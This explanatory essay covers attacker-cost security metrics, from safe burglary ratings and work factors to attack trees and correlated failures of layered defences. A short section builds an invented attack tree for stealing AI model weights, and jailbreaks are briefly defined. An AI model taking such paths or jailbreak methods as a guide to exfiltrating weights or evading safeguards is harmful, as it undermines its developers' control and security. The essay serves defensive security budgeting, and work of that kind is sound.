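# Measuring layered security by attacker cost, and using it to budget the security of AI systems

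## What does it mean to measure security by the attacker's effort?

Security can be measured by the effort an attacker needs to defeat it. A safe's burglary rating, for example, measures how long the safe holds out against skilled people with a known set of tools. Computer security had adopted the idea by the 1970s, though it fits software less well than safes, and the same problem arises when protecting an AI model.

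In the United States, the best-known burglary ratings come from UL, a testing company formerly called Underwriters Laboratories. UL (2009) lists ten classes in its safe standard, from TL-15 (tools, 15 minutes, attack on the door and front face) to TXTL-60X6 (torches, explosives and tools, 60 minutes, attack on the body as well). In the TL-15 test, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled testers get 15 minutes to open the door or cut a hole of six square inches. Their permitted tools include drills no thicker than half an inch. If they fail, the safe passes. The clock runs only while a tool is on the safe, as the dealer Safe and Vault Store explains, and the testers have the blueprints and may take a safe apart beforehand to see how it works.

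The 15-minute figure therefore applies only to a specific combination of safe, team, toolkit and goal. UL's classes for vault doors range from 15 minutes to two hours, according to the scope reproduced by the vendor Lasting Safe. They exclude attacks with explosives or a thermal lance, a burning rod that cuts through steel, so they do not measure how long a door would withstand a burglar with a lance.

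The effort a burglar needs also depends on whether the break-in must stay secret. According to the DoD Lock Program's *Security Filing Cabinets*, a Class 5 cabinet, which the US government approves for classified papers, resists forced entry for 10 man-minutes, covert entry for 30 man-minutes and surreptitious entry for 20 man-hours. Forced entry leaves obvious damage, covert entry leaves traces that only an inspector would find, and surreptitious entry leaves no detectable trace. By these ratings, a burglar who must leave no trace needs 120 times as much labour as one who doesn't mind leaving obvious damage. Requirements for other cabinets also depend on whether secrecy matters. According to the DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers*, the cabinet meant only for weapons is required to resist only forced entry, while the Class 6 cabinet, typically used for documents,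 has no forced-entry requirement. Undetected entry matters more for documents because a secret plan is worth most to someone who has read it while its owner still relies on it, whereas a stolen rifle is a loss whether or not anyone notices.

### Attacker cost and its units

A safe door is an example of a security control, which is any measure that prevents, slows, detects or limits an attack. The minutes of work needed to get past a control are only part of the attacker cost, which is everything an attacker must spend to reach a goal: money, labour, time, computation and the risk of being caught. Skill counts as a scarce kind of labour.

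Some of these convert into one another. A member of Sandia National Laboratories' red team, which attacks systems at their owners' request to test them, told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that an adversary cannot learn everything and will "hire the expertise" it lacks. Money can therefore buy skill, but hiring takes time, and each recruit is another person who might reveal the plan. Labour and calendar time convert only in some tasks. A thousand computers finish a password search about a thousand times sooner than one, using the same total computation, but extra burglars do not shorten the wait for a night watchman to go home.

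Risk is the hardest to convert. Sandia's *Red Team Methodology* distinguishes an adversary's measurable capabilities (knowledge, access and resources) from intangibles such as risk tolerance and motivation. One can still force everything into dollars for a particular attacker:

C = M + wL + pK

The attacker's cost is M + wL + pK, where M is money spent on tools and access, L is hours of labour at a wage w, p is the chance of being caught, and K is what the attacker would pay to avoid being caught. As an example with invented figures, suppose an intrusion needs $20,000 of equipment, 300 hours of skilled work and a 5 percent risk of arrest. A criminal who pays $100 an hour for labour and would pay $1 million to stay out of prison faces a cost of 20,000 + 30,000 + 50,000 = $100,000. An intelligence service that pays $60 an hour and works from a country that will never extradite its staff faces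 a cost of 20,000 + 18,000 + 0 = $38,000. A teenager who lacks both the skill and the contacts to hire someone skilled cannot carry out the attack, whatever cost the formula gives.

For the same system, the formula gives two prices and, in a third case, no price. Attacker cost is therefore better kept as a list of quantities until someone specifies the attacker. A single dollar figure hides a choice of w and K, and the choice of K is usually a guess.

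### The work factor principle

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. They added two more from analysts of physical security, warning that these apply "only imperfectly" to computers. One of the two is the work factor, which compares the cost of circumventing a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. In this sense, a work factor concerns one protection rather than a whole system.

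Saltzer and Schroeder's example is a password of four letters, which has 26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976 possibilities. Someone typing guesses at a terminal, at an assumed five seconds each, would need 26 days nonstop to try them all, and they allowed that one might call such a password adequate. For industrial espionage or military work, they had in mind a large computer that tries a million passwords a second, which would try them all in under half a second. Each additional letter multiplies the number of possibilities by 26. With twelve letters chosen at random, the defender types only eight more letters, but the same computer would need about 3,000 years to try every possibility.

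Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the attacker's effort cannot be calculated directly for many computer protections, because defeating them by systematic attack "may be logically impossible". They describe a hardware register that holds the limits of the memory a program may use. The hardware checks every memory reference against those limits, so a program that tries a million forbidden addresses is refused every time, and there is no key for it to guess. But the supervisor, the privileged program that runs the machine, sets the limits, and a mistake in the supervisor could give a user's program the wrong ones. An attacker must therefore wait for the hardware to fail or search for an error in the implementation. Saltzer and Schroeder thought reliable estimates of how long either would take were "very difficult to make".

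As a result, the password, a weak protection, has a work factor that anyone can compute, while the protection that no direct attack can beat has none. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating narrowly on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole. They had grounds for this warning, because in every penetration exercise they knew of, on many general-purpose systems, users had managed to write programs that reached information they weren't authorized to see.

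The calculation works best in cryptography. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and an attacker who tries them one by one finds the right one, on average, halfway through. At a hypothetical rate of a trillion keys a second, that takes about 5 billion billion years. Each added bit doubles the time. Even here, the figure is only an upper limit on the effort needed, because it covers one method of attack. An attacker could succeed with less effort by finding a mathematical shortcut through the cipher or stealing the key from an unlocked laptop.

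Software usually has no such ceiling to compute, and the effort needed to break in does not change smoothly. Before anyone knows of a flaw, a break-in requires a search of unknown length. After someone finds one, the next break-in may take only a few minutes, even though the system has not changed, and its owner may have no sign that anything has happened. Economists would call the search a fixed cost, and the effort of one more attack, once tools, skills and access already exist, a marginal cost. A safe has a version of this problem, because a burglar who learns the weak point of one model can use it on others, but he still has to drive to each house and drill.

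### Schudel and Wood's proposal

If nobody can calculate how much effort an indirect attack takes, it may still be possible to observe an attacker making that effort. Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood proposed this in "Adversary work factor as a metric for information assurance", a paper in the proceedings of a September 2000 workshop (dblp, *NSPW 2000*). Bellevue University's *Is it time of Security Rating of Software and Systems?* quotes their hypothesis that adversary work factor is "a quantifiable metric" that gives valuable insights into the relative strengths and weaknesses of complex information systems. Because the hypothesis concerns relative strengths and weaknesses, the metric would help to compare systems but need not show how much effort it would actually take to break any of them. Schudel and Wood then developed an approach for observing and reporting work factors.

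From 1998 DARPA, the US defence research agency, had Sandia's red team play a professional and very cautious cyber-terrorist in a series of exercises, and in April 1999 Schudel and Wood reported on the team's behaviour. The team spent most of its time gathering intelligence, and the rest exploring the live network, preparing, practising and attacking. It gave up rather than mount an attack whose risk exceeded its threshold, so fear of detection could end a campaign before money or time ran out. Another exercise in June 1999 tested whether a network that reconfigured itself during an attack would raise the adversary's work factor. Early analysis suggested that it did, although some of the support came from results the experimenters had not expected.

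UL's test for safes counts only the time the testers' tools are in use on the safe, and leaves out the time they spend studying beforehand. A rating for computer systems that copied this rule would leave out most of the time the red team spent.

The proposal got a qualified welcome. In *Information Assurance Measures and Metrics*, Vaughn, Henning and Siraj report on a May 2001 workshop in Williamsburg, Virginia, whose participants had hoped to find objective, quantitative measures of security but found few. The participants judged subjective measures more useful, and Vaughn and colleagues give adversary work factor as an example, calling it a form of penetration testing. They concede that such tests are not truly repeatable, but say the participants largely agreed that the results were meaningful. Adversary work factor still does not meet the workshop's own criterion that a good metric should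 give the same result when repeated, whether by the same evaluators or by different ones.

A red team's result tells the owner more when the team breaks in than when it fails. If the team breaks in after 200 hours (an invented figure), the owner learns that an equally able attacker with the same starting knowledge can do it in about that time, and perhaps in less with a better idea. If the team fails, the owner learns only that these people did not find a way within their budget. This is less of a problem for safes, because safes of a given model are nearly alike and testers can attack a sample, whereas two companies that run the same software may have configured it quite differently.

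Some writers still want systems to carry a security label. The Bellevue University post calls for a standardised work factor rating that would let buyers judge a system as they judge a safe. Mallery's *Overcoming Markets for Lemons in ICT Products and Services* gives the economic reason for one, which is that buyers who know less than the producer about how secure a product is will not pay for better security, so producers pass the risk on to them. He wants policy to favour measures that raise the adversary's work factor. The argument for such a rating is good, but the rating is still hard to produce. Vaughn and colleagues note that earlier attempts to give a system a single rating had "failed miserably".

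### Impossible, unaffordable, or not worth the price

People who call a system secure may mean any of three things, and a cost figure bears on only two of them.

People who call a system secure may mean that an attack is impossible. This is a logical claim about a description of the system. For example, no program can read outside its limits if the hardware works and the supervisor sets the limits correctly. The claim fails completely if one of these assumptions is wrong, but it doesn't depend on how much money the attacker has.

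Or they may mean that the attack costs more than the attacker can afford, which is the strict sense of "work factor". Whether this is true depends on the attacker, and it stops being true as computers get faster or tools get cheaper. In the invented example, a criminal who can raise only $30,000 can't afford the $100,000 intrusion, but one who can raise $1 million easily can.

The richer criminal may still decline because the attack is not worth the money. The return on attack is the attacker's gain divided by the attacker's cost. If the attack costs $100,000 and the stolen data would sell for $50,000, the return is 0.5, and a criminal who wants money will choose another target. This protection can disappear even if the defences stay the same. If the company collects ten times as much data of the same kind, the return rises to 5.

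I would expect confusing the last two claims to be the more common error in budgeting if the first were not so tempting to salespeople.

### From single protections to whole systems

A work factor describes one protection, but real systems have many. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks the attacker's goal into steps that are either alternatives or all required. Combining the costs of these steps gives the cost of the whole attack. Market prices and measured break-in times provide some of the step costs.

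Defence in depth means arranging several security controls so that the failure of one does not let the attacker reach their goal. Defenders hope that the effort needed to defeat each control adds up, but Vaughn and colleagues caution that combined protections follow "no known algebra" and that adding a countermeasure may make a system less secure.

Zero trust means checking every request for access on its own merits, wherever in the network it comes from. Saltzer and Schroeder described a forerunner, complete mediation, which is the principle that the system must check every access to every object for authority. They were wary of designs that gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check.

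Compartmentalisation means dividing a system so that breaking into one part does not open the others. It developed from the 1975 paper's principle of least privilege, under which every program and user works with the fewest privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder thought this principle could guide designers in deciding where to put the "firewalls".

A model-level attack works through an AI model's inputs, outputs or training data rather than through a flaw in ordinary software. A jailbreak, for example, is an input that makes a model comply with a request its safeguards should refuse. The attacker's effort depends on how long it takes to find something that works, as it does with an undiscovered software flaw, because there is no key of known length to search for.

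## How does an attack tree price a whole attack?

A thief can usually choose among several routes, each with several steps. An analyst uses an attack tree to price the routes from the bottom up, starting with steps small enough to price individually.

Attack trees are adapted from fault trees, which safety engineers have used since the 1960s to trace a failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it (*On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects*, 2022). In 1991 Weiss applied the idea to deliberate attacks, using the example of gaining administrator privileges on a UNIX computer. He also gave the first simple procedure for calculating values from the leaves up to the root, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013). Salter and colleagues coined the name "attack trees" in 1998. Weiss's version was the same formalism,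 but it went largely unnoticed (*Graph models for Cybersecurity*, 2023) until the cryptographer Bruce Schneier explained the method in a programmers' magazine (*Attack Trees*, 1999).

### Schneier's method

Schneier's first example is an attack tree for a safe. The root is the goal, opening the safe, and below it are four ways to do that: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of them is enough, so the root is an OR node. An AND node requires all its children. To overhear the combination, for example, a burglar must listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it. The analyst keeps dividing the attack into smaller steps until each leaf can be researched and given a figure.

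Only the leaves need figures. Two rules then give the cost of everything above them:

- An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, because the attacker needs only one of them.
- An AND node costs the sum of its children, because the attacker needs them all.

The cost at the root of the tree is the cost of the cheapest path. With Schneier's illustrative figures, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. He then supposes the owner pays this person more, which raises the bribe to $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because hiring thugs to threaten the person is now cheaper.

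The leaves can also hold yes-or-no values, such as whether a step is legal or needs special equipment. The analyst can use these to leave out steps that a particular attacker wouldn't or couldn't take. Bored graduate students probably won't bribe or blackmail anyone, so an analyst worried only about them can ignore those branches. If the contents of the safe are worth $100,000, the analyst can also ignore any attack that costs more.

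### A tree for stealing model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The following tree, with invented figures, shows three ways to copy the weights.

| Path | Steps, all required | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | Steal a login ($5,000), defeat the second factor ($15,000), gain storage permission ($40,000) | $60,000 |
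| B | Bribe an insider ($150,000) | $150,000 |
| C | Exploit the serving software ($80,000), then reach the weight store ($30,000) | $110,000 |

The second factor is an extra check at login, such as a hardware key, and the serving software passes users' requests to the model. Each path is an AND node, and the root is an OR node over the three, so stealing the weights costs $60,000.

If the defender replaces the second factor with one that costs $120,000 to defeat, the cost of path A rises to $165,000. The cost of the cheapest attack rises only from $60,000 to $110,000, because the thief can switch to path C. Making the second factor eight times as expensive to defeat makes the theft less than twice as expensive. A second factor that cost $65,000 to defeat would have had the same effect, because it would have raised the cost of path A to $110,000 too. More than half of the improvement is therefore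 wasted unless the defender also makes path C more expensive.

Schneier found the same kind of waste in debates about PGP, a program for encrypting email. People argued over whether its keys should have 1,024 or 2,048 bits. An attacker who wants to read a message can record the victim's keystrokes or modify the program on the victim's disk. Either is much easier than breaking the shorter key, so lengthening the key raises the cost of an attack that nobody would choose.

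### Why the rules work

The analyst has to work through the tree separately for money, time and skill, because they combine differently. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, give these pairs of rules, among others:

| Quantity | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Smallest | Sum |
| Time, steps one after another | Smallest | Sum |
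| Time, steps in parallel | Smallest | Largest |
| Skill needed | Lowest | Highest |
| Chance that the likeliest attack succeeds | Highest | Product |

Each pair works because the AND operation distributes over the OR operation. For money, this means that

a + min(b, c) = min(a + b, a + c)

If every route through a node also needs another step costing $40,000, that step adds the same amount to each route and doesn't change which is cheapest. The analyst can therefore pick the cheapest option at each OR node without looking at the rest of the tree, and find the cost of the cheapest attack in one pass from the leaves to the root. In 2005, the computer scientists Mauw and Oostdijk identified the condition this method relies on, which is that adding the same cost to every route never changes which is cheapest. That condition guarantees a correct result only if no step appears under more than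 one parent.

### When two branches share a step

Suppose a thief needs a password and a signing key, both are on an engineer's laptop, and compromising the laptop costs $50,000. The AND rule adds the cost of getting the password to the cost of getting the key, for a total of $100,000. But the thief only has to compromise the laptop once to get both, so the attack costs $50,000.

Many "attack trees" are not trees in the mathematical sense, because steps with several parents are common. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) gives the example of a forged badge in an attack on an office. Whether the cost of such a step counts once or twice also depends on what a leaf represents. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) points out that writers disagree about this. Some treat leaves as actions and others as subgoals. If the leaf is the subgoal of controlling the laptop,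 reaching it once serves both branches, but if it is the action of sending a fraudulent email, the thief might have to send two.

When cost is measured in money, the mistake always makes the system look more expensive to attack than it is, because the rule can count the same step twice but never omits a step the attacker needs. Removing duplicates from the final answer doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the thief could also get the password from a colleague for $30,000 and the key from a backup for $30,000. The rule gives a total of $60,000 for these two steps, with no duplicates to remove, even though the laptop still supplies both items for $50,000.

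The laptop is the best choice for getting both items, though it is the worse choice for either one alone, so the analyst can no longer settle one OR node without considering the others. Checking every possible set of steps is reliable, but each additional step doubles the number of sets, and 30 steps make more than a billion. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard when branches can share steps. A fast method for every such tree would also give fast methods for a large family of famous problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof starts from one of these problems, deciding whether a list of logical conditions, each with several ways to satisfy it, can all hold at once. An attacker who needs several items, each available from several places, faces a similar problem.

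Their algorithm avoids much of this work in practice by using a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart. The diagram takes the steps in a fixed order and branches on whether the attacker performs each one. A branch ends as soon as the goal is certain or out of reach, and branches merge where the remaining possibilities are the same. The algorithm then works back from the ends. At each point, it compares the cost if the attacker skips the step with the cost if the attacker performs it, and keeps the smaller. Each step appears at most once on any route through the diagram, so the algorithm never counts its cost more than once.

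In an example from Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, the attacker must do a or b, and must also do b or c, where a costs 3, b costs 2 and c costs 4. The simple rule picks b both times and counts its cost twice, giving 4. The diagram branches on b first. If the attacker does b, the attack is complete at a cost of 2. If not, the attacker needs both a and c, which together cost 7. The diagram therefore gives a minimum cost of 2.

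In the worst case, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of steps, but it is often small in practice. The analyst can also solve part of the tree separately and replace it with a single leaf, if that part connects to the rest only through its top node. The required skill needs no special treatment because the AND rule takes the highest level rather than a sum, so breaking into the laptop twice requires no more skill than doing it once.

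### When the attack may fail

A cheap attack that rarely works may be less attractive than an expensive one that usually does. Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, therefore model an attacker who wants money and takes the path with the highest expected profit:

expected profit = s(G − F₁) − (1 − s)F₂ − E

Here s is the chance of success, G is the gain from success, and E is what the attacker spends on the attack itself. F₁ and F₂ are the average penalties after a success and after a failure, each equal to the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. An attack is considered unlikely if its expected profit is negative.

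In their first example, an attack costs $14,000, has a 10 percent chance of success and gains $150,000 if it succeeds. A successful attacker has a 1 percent chance of paying a $200,000 penalty, so the expected penalty F₁ is $2,000. An unsuccessful one has a 10 percent chance of paying $10,000, so F₂ is $1,000. The expected profit is 0.1 × $148,000 − 0.9 × $1,000 − $14,000 = −$100, a small loss, so a rational attacker would not attack.

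Their main example comes from a real analysis of a software company, simplified and with the numbers changed for confidentiality. A competitor wants to steal unreleased code and get a product to market first, which would be worth $6 million. Hiring a hacker to get the code costs only $11,000 but works 0.27 percent of the time, mostly because the company probably has no bug that the hacker could exploit. Hiring a robber costs $101,000 and works 45 percent of the time. Schneier's OR rule would pick the hacker. By expected profit, robbery is far better, at about $2.5 million against $4,300, before the cost of turning the code into a product. With that cost and its risks included, the whole plan makes an expected $319,000. (An attacker who can keep trying after a failure would face a different calculation.)

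The company then considers two security packages. The $2 million package halves the chance that the robber's break-in succeeds, so the competitor expects to lose $896,000. The $1 million package doubles the chance of catching the robber, but the competitor still expects to make $219,000. Buldas and colleagues recommend the more expensive package because only that one makes the attack unprofitable.

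The recommendation depends on the competitor's fear of penalties. A foreign state beyond the reach of the courts might face none, and if every penalty in the example is zero, the attack has an expected profit of $114,000 even against the more expensive package.

Adding these quantities also makes the calculation less reliable. At an AND node, the method multiplies the chances of success, which is correct only if the steps succeed or fail independently. Kordy and colleagues note that probabilities, unlike simple costs, generally need such an extra assumption or a different method. Buldas and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best child at each OR node may also miss the most profitable attack overall. Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, give rules for the exact figure and prove that it is never lower than the quicker method's, so the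 quicker method could show a loss for an attack that would make money. The time needed for the exact calculation grows exponentially with the size of the tree, so it is practical only for small trees.

### Adding the defender's choices

A plain attack tree represents defences only through their effect on the leaf costs. *Attack–defense trees* (2012) describes this as a limitation because it hides how defences lead to new attacks, which then require new defences. An attack-defence tree has nodes for both attacks and defences, and each kind can counter the other. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) gives the example of an attack on a server. A firewall stops an outsider, but an insider can still use a colleague's password, and a thief can still carry the server away. The paper also warns that "What are the costs?" can't be answered for such a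 tree without specifying whose costs are meant, and whether they are the minimum, maximum or average.

In *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025) assign costs to both sides' actions. The defender moves first, then the attacker sees the defences and chooses the cheapest attack that still works. Each set of defences therefore gives a pair of numbers, the defender's spending and the attacker's cost. A set is ruled out if another costs the defender no more and the attacker no less, and is better on at least one of the two counts. The remaining sets form the Pareto front, which shows the highest attacker cost the defender can force at each level of spending.

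In one example, the attacker can use either of two attacks, which cost 5 and 10. The defender can block the cheaper attack for 4 and the more expensive one for 8.

| Defences bought | Defender spends | Attacker's cheapest reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 |
| Block the cheaper attack | 4 | 10 |
| Block the more expensive attack | 8 | 5 |
| Block both | 12 | No attack works |

The third option is not on the Pareto front because it costs the defender 8 and the attacker still pays 5, the same as with no defense.

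The defences in this model block a step completely, whereas the stronger second factor in the weight-theft tree only made a step more expensive. The model can still represent that upgrade by giving the attacker two ways to defeat the second factor. One costs $15,000 and is blocked by the upgrade, and the other costs $120,000 and still works. With the upgrade in place, the attacker's cheapest option is path C, at $110,000.

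Counting a shared step more than once can distort the Pareto front and make a defence look much stronger than it is. Copae and colleagues analysed a tree for stealing money from a bank account, either at a cash machine or through online banking, in which a single phishing attack can yield both the username and the password. When they treated the phishing as two separate attacks, a defender who spent 30 units could apparently force the thief to spend 150, but when they counted it once, the same 30 units could force the thief to spend at most 90.

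The accurate calculation, which uses decision diagrams, is slower. For random trees of 300 to 325 nodes, it took roughly 1,000 seconds, while the simple method took about a thousandth of a second on trees without shared steps. That wait is acceptable for a risk analysis, but the method will still be impractical for some trees, because the front can double in size with each additional defence. Copae and colleagues also say their case study leaves out uncertainty in the figures.

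### Missing branches and guessed figures

Critics of attack trees object that analysts forget attacks. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, so a forgotten alternative can make the true cost lower than the calculated one, but never higher. Even if every leaf is correct, the figure at the root is therefore only an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack. Suppose someone could steal a backup of the weights for $20,000 (another invented figure), and the tree omitted this attack. Improving the second factor would not change the cost of that theft.

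Schneier concedes that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack". He recommends asking someone else to add to the tree, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Analysts can also use each other's finished trees, such as one for a program or a type of lock, as branches of a larger tree. More recently, researchers have had AI agents draft the trees. The evaluation in *ThreatForest* (2026) includes a five-point rating of how completely each tree covers the ways in and the phases of an attack. All of this makes gaps less likely, but raters can only check a tree against attacks they already know about, so the rating can't reveal an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

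The other common objection is that the leaf values are guesses. Buldas and colleagues reply that any adequate risk analysis requires figures such as the price of bribing an employee, and that a tree at least gives analysts a systematic way to identify which figures they need. They add that an estimate to the nearest order of magnitude is often enough, because at an OR node the analyst only needs to know which child is best.

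This reply works when the alternatives are far apart in cost, as robbery and hacking are in their example. It doesn't work for the weight-theft tree, where any of the three paths could be the cheapest if each could cost half or twice its estimate. It also doesn't help decide whether an attack is profitable. In the stolen-code example, the competitor's expected profit of $319,000 would become a loss if the gain were $5.2 million rather than $6 million, an error of about 13 percent. Few companies could estimate a rival's gain that accurately.

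A more cautious analyst can give each leaf a range of values instead of a single one. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that sets of uncertain values fit into the same algebra, and *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information* (Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues, 2018) addresses the case where some values are missing. If every cost in the weight-theft tree could be half or twice its estimate, the theft costs between $30,000 and $120,000 with the old second factor and between $55,000 and $220,000 with the new one. The ranges overlap, so the defender cannot promise that the theft now costs more than $110,000, or even more than $60,000. But the upgrade can't make the theft cheaper, and it raises the cost if path A really was the cheapest.

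## When does another layer of defence raise the attacker's cost?

A second layer of defence can multiply the attacker's cost, add to it or leave it unchanged. The effect depends on whether the attacker has to get past both layers in a single attempt and whether the same trick defeats both.

Suppose two layers protect a system and each lets through 1 attempt in 100 (the figures are invented). If the layers fail independently, each attempt must pass both at once, and the attacker can't tell which layer refused an attempt, then 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds. The attacker needs 10,000 attempts on average. If the attacker can solve the first layer, keep that solution and then work on the second, the average falls to 100 + 100 = 200. If every input that passes the first layer also passes the second, the average is 100, the same as with one layer.

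An error message that helps the attacker can waste most of the money spent on a second layer of defence. The same two layers can take an attacker 10,000 attempts to get past, or only 200, depending on what a refusal reveals. Saltzer and Schroeder's four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities, but if the computer showed which letter was the first wrong one, 4 × 26 = 104 guesses would always be enough.

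All three attacks are cheap at $0.10 an attempt. If each attempt also has a 5 percent chance of getting the attacker's account closed, and a new account costs $20, the expected cost of an attempt rises to $0.10 + 0.05 × $20 = $1.10.

| How the layers relate | Average attempts | Cost without detection | Cost with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, passed together, no sign of which refused | 10,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
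| Solved one after the other | 200 | $20 | $220 |
| The same inputs pass both | 100 | $10 | $110 |

Detection multiplies the attacker's cost by 11 in every row, including the last, where the second layer adds nothing. A defender can therefore rely on this increase without knowing how the two layers relate.

Many buyers multiply the failure rates of their security products to estimate the combined failure rate. They expect two products that each miss 1 attack in 100 to miss only 1 in 10,000 together. Dark Reading's *When Layers On Layers Of Security Equals LOL Security* quotes a report on this calculation by NSS Labs, a company that tested security products. NSS Labs found that the result "significantly overestimates" the protection because the products tend to miss the same attacks.

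### Why layers fail together

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, brought to security a formula from research on reliability. They apply it to two intrusion detectors, A and B, which watch for signs of an attack:

chance that both miss = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

Q_A is the average chance that detector A misses an attack, and Q_B is the same for detector B. The covariance measures whether the attacks that are hard for A to detect are also hard for B. It is zero if the two fail independently, positive if they tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each tends to catch the attacks that the other misses.

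The covariance can make two layers miss ten times as many attempts as multiplying their miss rates predicts. Suppose that 10 percent of attempts are of a difficult kind, that each layer independently misses a tenth of these, and that neither misses any others. Each layer then misses 1 in 100 attempts overall, so multiplication predicts that both will miss 1 in 10,000. In fact both miss 1 percent of the difficult attempts, which is 1 in 1,000 of all attempts. An attacker who works out which kind is difficult will send only that kind, and will get through once in 100 attempts. The averages depend on the mix of attacks, which the attacker controls, as Littlewood and Strigini point out.

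Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probability against security specialists who object that attackers act deliberately rather than at random. Even when attacks are deliberate, they argue, the owner doesn't know when the next successful one will come or how it will work. They use the formula to show what a defender has to find out, and don't expect precise predictions from it. Separate test scores for two detectors are not enough, because the best pair may not be the two that score best alone. They recommend testing detectors against each type of attack separately, so that a buyer can pick two with different weaknesses.

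They distinguish three ways of making layers differ. Separation keeps the layers from sharing causes of failure, for example by giving them separate power supplies. Forced diversity makes the designs differ, in the hope that their flaws will differ too. Tailored diversity makes each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others. Separation can at best achieve independence, but the other two could in principle do better by achieving a negative covariance.

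How much another layer helps depends on the attack. The internet's directory of names relies on 13 root servers, any one of which could in principle keep the service going. Physically destroying all the sites, or guessing a separate, well-chosen key for each, takes close to 13 times the effort of doing so for one, because each server adds about the same amount of effort to the total. If all 13 run software with the same flaw, an attacker who has found it needs hardly any extra effort for the other 12. If corrupted data on one server can spread to the rest, the attacker needs to break into only one, so extra servers only provide more targets.

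#### Shared software, administrators and assumptions

The most obvious common cause of failure is the same software running in two places. *Synergistic Security for the Industrial Internet of Things* (2018) assumes that an attacker who finds a vulnerability in one type of component can typically compromise every copy of it. Buying different software helps, but different programs can still fail together. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson showed this for separately written versions of a program. One reason is that different programmers make mistakes in the same difficult parts of a task. Littlewood and Strigini say that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct", but also that systems built from several versions were on average much more reliable than single versions.

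Two layers may also share an administrator. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one layer costs $60,000 to defeat and the next $80,000, or $140,000 in total. If an attacker can take over a single administrator's account for $50,000 and use it to switch off both layers, the attack costs $50,000. Adding a third layer managed from the same account would not raise that cost. *Layered Security* (Johnston, 2010) gives a physical example in which an attacker bribes a guard to cut the power briefly, which disables every electronic layer in the building.

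Shared assumptions are harder to spot because they don't appear on a diagram of the network. A fence and a badge reader both work only if the attacker is an outsider, so an employee with a badge gets past both. Two detectors may both look for attacks on the same list. Groups of AI models that check results also tend to make errors together, and *The Honest Quorum Problem* says that their diversity must be "measured rather than assumed". The diversity of filters around a language model should be measured too.

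### What tests of real products found

Frei (2013), in *Correlation Of Detection Failures*, measured how often commercial security products miss the same exploits (code or data that takes advantage of a software flaw). NSS Labs had tested 37 products from 24 vendors against up to 1,711 exploits, and Frei compared the results for 606 pairs of products. For 97 percent of the pairs, at least one exploit got past both products.

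| Type of product | One product misses | Two products both miss | Rough prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network devices | 5.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Software on users' computers | 45.4% | 26.0% | 20.6% |

The predictions come from squaring the average miss rate for one product, which is rough because some products were much better than others. Adding a second network device cut the share of missed exploits by a factor of about seven, less than half the factor expected if the devices missed exploits independently.

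The difference between the predicted and actual results grew with the number of layers. In the 2013 test of nine firewalls, a model that assumed the firewalls failed independently predicted that no exploit would get past more than three, but eight exploits got past all nine. For an attacker who already has one of those eight exploits, getting past nine firewalls costs no more than getting past one.

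Frei argues that most vendors have the same gaps because they buy the same reports of new threats. These products are long out of date, and he combined the results of separate tests rather than running the products in series. Most of the exploits also targeted published vulnerabilities. If no vendor has heard of a flaw, there is even less reason to expect one product to catch what another misses.

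### Routes around every layer

Another layer of defence raises the cost of an attack only if it is on the attacker's cheapest path. *Measuring and Improving the Effectiveness of Defense in Depth Postures* therefore says that a good design is narrow as well as deep, with few independent routes to the target.

To measure this, the analyst draws the network as a graph and gives each kind of weakness a colour. Depth is the smallest number of different colours on any route to the target. If one route passes through five machines with the same flaw and no other, the depth is one, because the attacker can use the same exploit on all five. Width is the smallest number of colours the defender would have to remove to close every route. Finding either number exactly is NP-hard, like finding the cheapest attack in a tree with shared steps, but fast approximations work well.

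Neither number measures the attacker's cost. A route with three colours could cost the attacker less than a route with one if the three weaknesses are trivial to exploit and the one is not. This is why the same work lists strength as a third requirement.

### Blockade and delay

Layers can protect a system by keeping every attacker out or by slowing attackers down until someone notices them. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) calls these strategies blockade and delay, and gives a simple model of each.

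In a blockade, each of n layers has a chance p of failing against an attacker, and there are N attackers. If everything is independent, the chance that at least one of them gets through is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

With three layers that each fail a tenth of the time, one attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through all three, and the chance that at least one of 100 attackers gets through is about 10 percent. If the number of attackers rises to 1,000, adding a fourth such layer brings that chance back to about 10 percent. Lohn finds this encouraging because the number of layers needed grows much more slowly than the number of attackers.

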